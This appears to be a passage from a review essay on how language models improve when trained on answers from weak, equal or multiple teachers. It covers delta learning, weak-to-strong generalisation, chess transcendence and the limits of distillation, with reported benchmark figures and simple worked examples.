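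Whether this works depends on what the model can do at the start. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to recall facts from its parameters and to use new facts given in the prompt, then tested it on questions that need both. A model fine-tuned only on the separate skills did far worse than one trained directly on combined questions. After GRPO training on combined questions, the model generalised only if it had already learned both skills before GRPO began.

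What a model learns from reinforcement learning also depends on the problems it is trained on. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained one group of models on single operations, applied to inputs such as lists of numbers, and another on sequences of operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but didn't reliably improve performance on sequences. Training on sequences greatly improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. The transfer to longer addition problems that STaR showed may therefore not extend to combining separate operations, because a longer sum only repeats a procedure that the model has already been trained on as a whole.

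Reinforcement learning on combined tasks still needs some successes to reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string functions on 512 held-out problems. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning never reached 3% accuracy. Fine-tuning on composed examples brought the model to about 40% on chains drawn from all 21 functions, and to 48% on chains drawn from the 11 that leave a string's length unchanged. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%, with half as many training tokens as the failed runs.

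## Students that outperform the models that taught them

The teachers in the last section were stronger than their students. Researchers have also improved students with answers from models no better than the students, which seems to contradict the label claim from section two. Imitating such answers usually makes a model worse, but comparing two of them, or combining answers from many teachers, can improve it.

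### Preferring a poor answer to a worse one

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions. Its developers' recipe for the next stage of training used 271,000 prompts, answers from much larger models, and about $10,000 worth of judgments from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every preferred answer and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, with no judge comparing the answers. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

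The table gives scores for the student and for the better teacher in each pair. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a length limit. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare the model's replies with another model's.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
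| Teacher: Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.2 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| Student after 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Teacher: Llama 3.2 3B | 75.7 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 18.7 | 55.5 |
| Student after 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Teacher: Qwen 2.5 3B | 77.7 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Student after 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Student after the original recipe | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

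The best of the cheap pairs matched the original recipe. GSM8K gives the cleanest evidence on multi-step reasoning, because the first two teachers were weaker than the student there, yet the student gained 3.8 and 5.5 points. On MATH, every preferred teacher started ahead of the student, so the student may simply have learned from better solutions. Every pair raised IFEval scores less than GSM8K scores. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, where the last pair tripled the student's score, making it twice the better teacher's. But on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the same pair raised the student's score only from 69.2 to 69.4. The tests measured only accuracy, so the effect on coverage is unknown.

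Two controls link the improvement to the comparison between preferred and rejected answers. In a pilot with answers from older, weaker models, training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it to prefer them to the rejected ones raised the average to 64.5. In the other control, researchers trained the same model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average rose to 64.3. When they trained it to prefer the smaller model's answers instead, its average fell to 63.2.

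### Why the difference can point the right way

Suppose the student checks its arithmetic in 80% of its answers, the better teacher in 60% and the worse teacher in 30%. Imitating the better teacher would pull the student down towards 60%. But preference training pairs the two teachers' answers and favours the better teacher's. If the teachers write independently, only the preferred answer contains a check in 42% of pairs (0.6 × 0.7), and only the rejected answer does in 12% (0.4 × 0.3). Training therefore rewards checking far more often than it penalises it, and can push the student above 80%.

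When both teachers make a mistake equally often, its effects on the student cancel out. If each writes "there are 2 days in a day" in 20% of its solutions, the sentence appears only in the preferred answer in 16% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in another 16%. Shared errors therefore do little harm here, although a majority vote would not correct them. This is one reason to take both teachers from the same model family.

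A comparison also doesn't specify how far the model should move in the preferred direction. Geng and colleagues took a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers instead reduced the average to 4.4.

They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, where a model is just a direction in a space with many dimensions and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. On average, training moves the student along

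θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖,

the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. Let α_c, α_r and α_0 be the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the true direction. The student improves at first if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 · h > 0,

where h measures how far the errors in the difference line up with errors the student already has. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so h is usually close to zero. For an 80% accurate student and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

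The theorem helps explain why the student improves, but is less helpful in explaining the size of the gain. If all three models' errors in that example are exactly at right angles to each other, the best possible step raises the student to only about 80.2%, and a step about twice as long cancels the improvement. The language model gained six points on average, probably in part because the comparisons brought out abilities it already had.

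### When the difference is mostly style

Training on a difference can't tell a useful habit from a useless one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that someone who sees only whether each answer has a certain feature can pick out the preferred answer with accuracy

1/2 + 1/2 · |p_c − p_r|,

where p_c and p_r are the rates at which the two teachers produce the feature. With checking at 60% and 30%, that is 65%. The formula is the same for bullet points. In their data, Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting marks separated the preferred and rejected answers of one pair of models perfectly. More data from the same two models doesn't remove the shortcut.

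OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, gained an average of 4.8 points across four tests after training on a dataset in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. It lost 0.1 points when the answers to the same prompts came from single pairs of teacher models, with no judge. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, worked better than single pairs for three of the four students tested, but was much less effective than using the judged data.

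These results limit Geng and colleagues' method but don't quite contradict it. Many of Curci and colleagues' preferred answers came from models with 27 or 32 billion parameters, while the students had between 1 and 8 billion. Geng and colleagues had already found that their student got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model over those from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. They suspect that the rejected answers were also better than the student's own, so training made good answers less likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a released open model, used both single-pair comparisons and GPT-judged ones and found that they improved different skills.

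### Comparisons between reasoning trajectories

Lee, Zhou and colleagues applied the method to long mathematical reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026). The student, Nemotron-8B, was already a capable reasoner. The preferred solutions came from s1-7B and the rejected ones from s1-3B, and nobody checked the answers. The student improved about as much as it did when trained on the much stronger DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which the researchers had sorted into right and wrong. Imitating s1-7B's solutions made the student worse.

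A second experiment complicates the explanation. The researchers paired one model's solutions in every combination of right and wrong answers. The student's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% each time, even when it learned to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. But if reversed labels also help, some of the gain may not depend on which solution in each pair is marked as preferred. Training with the preferred solution chosen at random would show how much.

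In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got larger gains for Qwen3-8B from three pairs of teachers, all weaker than the student in their tests. Training on answers to 7,473 GSM8K problems raised the student's average on four tests of reasoning and knowledge from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the pair. Training on each pair separately and then merging the parameter changes raised it to 79.3, while training on all the pairs in one run raised it to only 74.9. On GSM8K, the merged model scored 95.5, up from 88.0.

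The labels were noisy. In most pairs of answers, both were right or both were wrong. When only one was right on the reasoning problems, it came from the larger teacher only about two-thirds of the time. The most useful pair of teachers was two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so some of the gain may be R1's way of reasoning passed on indirectly. Model size also isn't always a reliable guide. A pair of search agents, each trained in a simulated search environment, made the student worse.

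### A chess model that outplays its teachers

Imitation alone can also produce a student better than its teachers, if it has many of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to continue written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The training games came from players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. None of the models received a view of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The first two played at a rating of around 1500, but only at a low sampling temperature.

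Temperature, written τ, controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. It chooses each option with a probability proportional to

p^(1/τ),

where p is the probability it learned in training. At τ = 1 it samples from what it learned, and close to zero it almost always picks the most probable option.

Suppose three teachers face the same three positions in separate games. Each blunders in a different position and plays the right move in the other two. A model that learns from all of them gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in every position. At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, it is right two-thirds of the time, like its teachers. At τ = 0.25, that probability rises to 16/17, or about 94%, and near τ = 0 the model plays all three positions correctly.

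If all three teachers play the same wrong move in the first position and the right moves in the other two, each still scores two out of three. But the training data never contains the right move for the first position, so the model can't score more than two out of three at any temperature. If only two of the teachers play that wrong move, the model's probability of playing the right one is 1/3 at temperature 1, and lowering the temperature to 0.25 cuts it to 6%.

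Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator of a random mixture of teachers can't beat the best of them at a sampling temperature of τ = 1, because its expected score is the teachers' average score. Lowering the temperature works as a majority vote. In their experiment, this raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions, which is consistent with it mainly removing occasional blunders.

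The third model did not outplay its teachers. Its training games were less varied than the other models', at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, while a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They also say their results are evidence that the models remove errors, not that they develop new abstract reasoning.

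### Facts that no single teacher could combine

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student model can do more than take a majority vote of its teachers. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each wrote about part of it. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right but made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Even shared misconceptions did little harm if the experts mostly wrote about what they knew, because the correct version of each fact then appeared more often than the wrong one.

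The hardest questions needed two facts from different experts, such as where a person was born and what language people speak there. No expert knew both. A model with 1 billion parameters was trained on all the single facts, along with 80,000 two-fact questions that individual experts could answer. It got 34% of the hardest questions right, compared with 20% for the better of two simple shortcuts. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got over 60% right.

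Written steps help here because they split a question that no teacher could answer into two questions that some teacher could answer. The student clearly reasons beyond each of its sources, although the training data contained the pattern of combining two facts, and the facts were correct. The student would still fail on a chain that needs a fact no teacher knows.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

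The best-known earlier study of this question came from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to label data for much larger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same measure.

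Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When finding the best move in chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, but the share passed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This pattern fits Burns and colleagues' explanation that weak labels bring out what a large model already knows. Classifying sentiment needs little beyond that existing knowledge, whereas a chess puzzle may need calculation that the student can't yet do.

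Students also picked up some of their supervisors' errors. With unlimited data, a student that imitated its supervisor exactly would recover none of the performance gap. Students of much weaker supervisors often improved early in training and then got worse. On the language tasks, adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% when student and supervisor differed most in size. For chess, training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, improved results.

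Follow-up work found similar limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, on an image task, the recovered share shrank steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend on the weak model's accuracy and calibration, and warns against training too long on the weak model's labels.

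### Many cheap solutions or a few costly ones

Weak teachers have another advantage when their wrong solutions can be filtered out with an answer key. The compute needed to generate text is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model one-third as large can write about three solutions with the compute the larger model uses for one. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) found that, with the same compute, repeated sampling from a smaller model can solve more problems and produce more varied solutions. Models fine-tuned on the smaller model's data could consistently outperform those fine-tuned on the larger model's.

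Whether this works depends on how much weaker the small model is. Suppose the large model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and the small one in 15%. Ten attempts by the large model include a success 97% of the time, and thirty by the small model 99%. On a harder problem, with success rates of 3% and 0.5%, the figures are 26% and 14%. For hard problems, the small model does better only if its success rate is more than about a third of the large one's. When the small model seldom finds valid steps, its right answers are also more likely to rest on faulty ones, as in section four's example of 1,000 problems.

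### What imitation of a stronger model misses

A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a stronger student. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved their style and instruction following, but did much less for factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowdworkers had trouble seeing the difference. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitating GPT-4 greatly improved scores on instruction following, since those tests mostly measure what imitation transfers well.

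Reasoning can transfer too, as the last section's model distilled from R1 shows, but that student had 7 billion parameters. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from long solutions or from larger teachers. The literature review in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) lists later studies in which small students got worse after training on even a little data with long solutions, and in which the strongest teacher wasn't always the best.

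Long solutions may be harder for a small student because errors accumulate over more steps. Li and colleagues addressed this by mixing long solutions with short ones, or a large teacher's solutions with a smaller teacher's. Small students reasoned significantly better after training on the mixture than on either kind alone.
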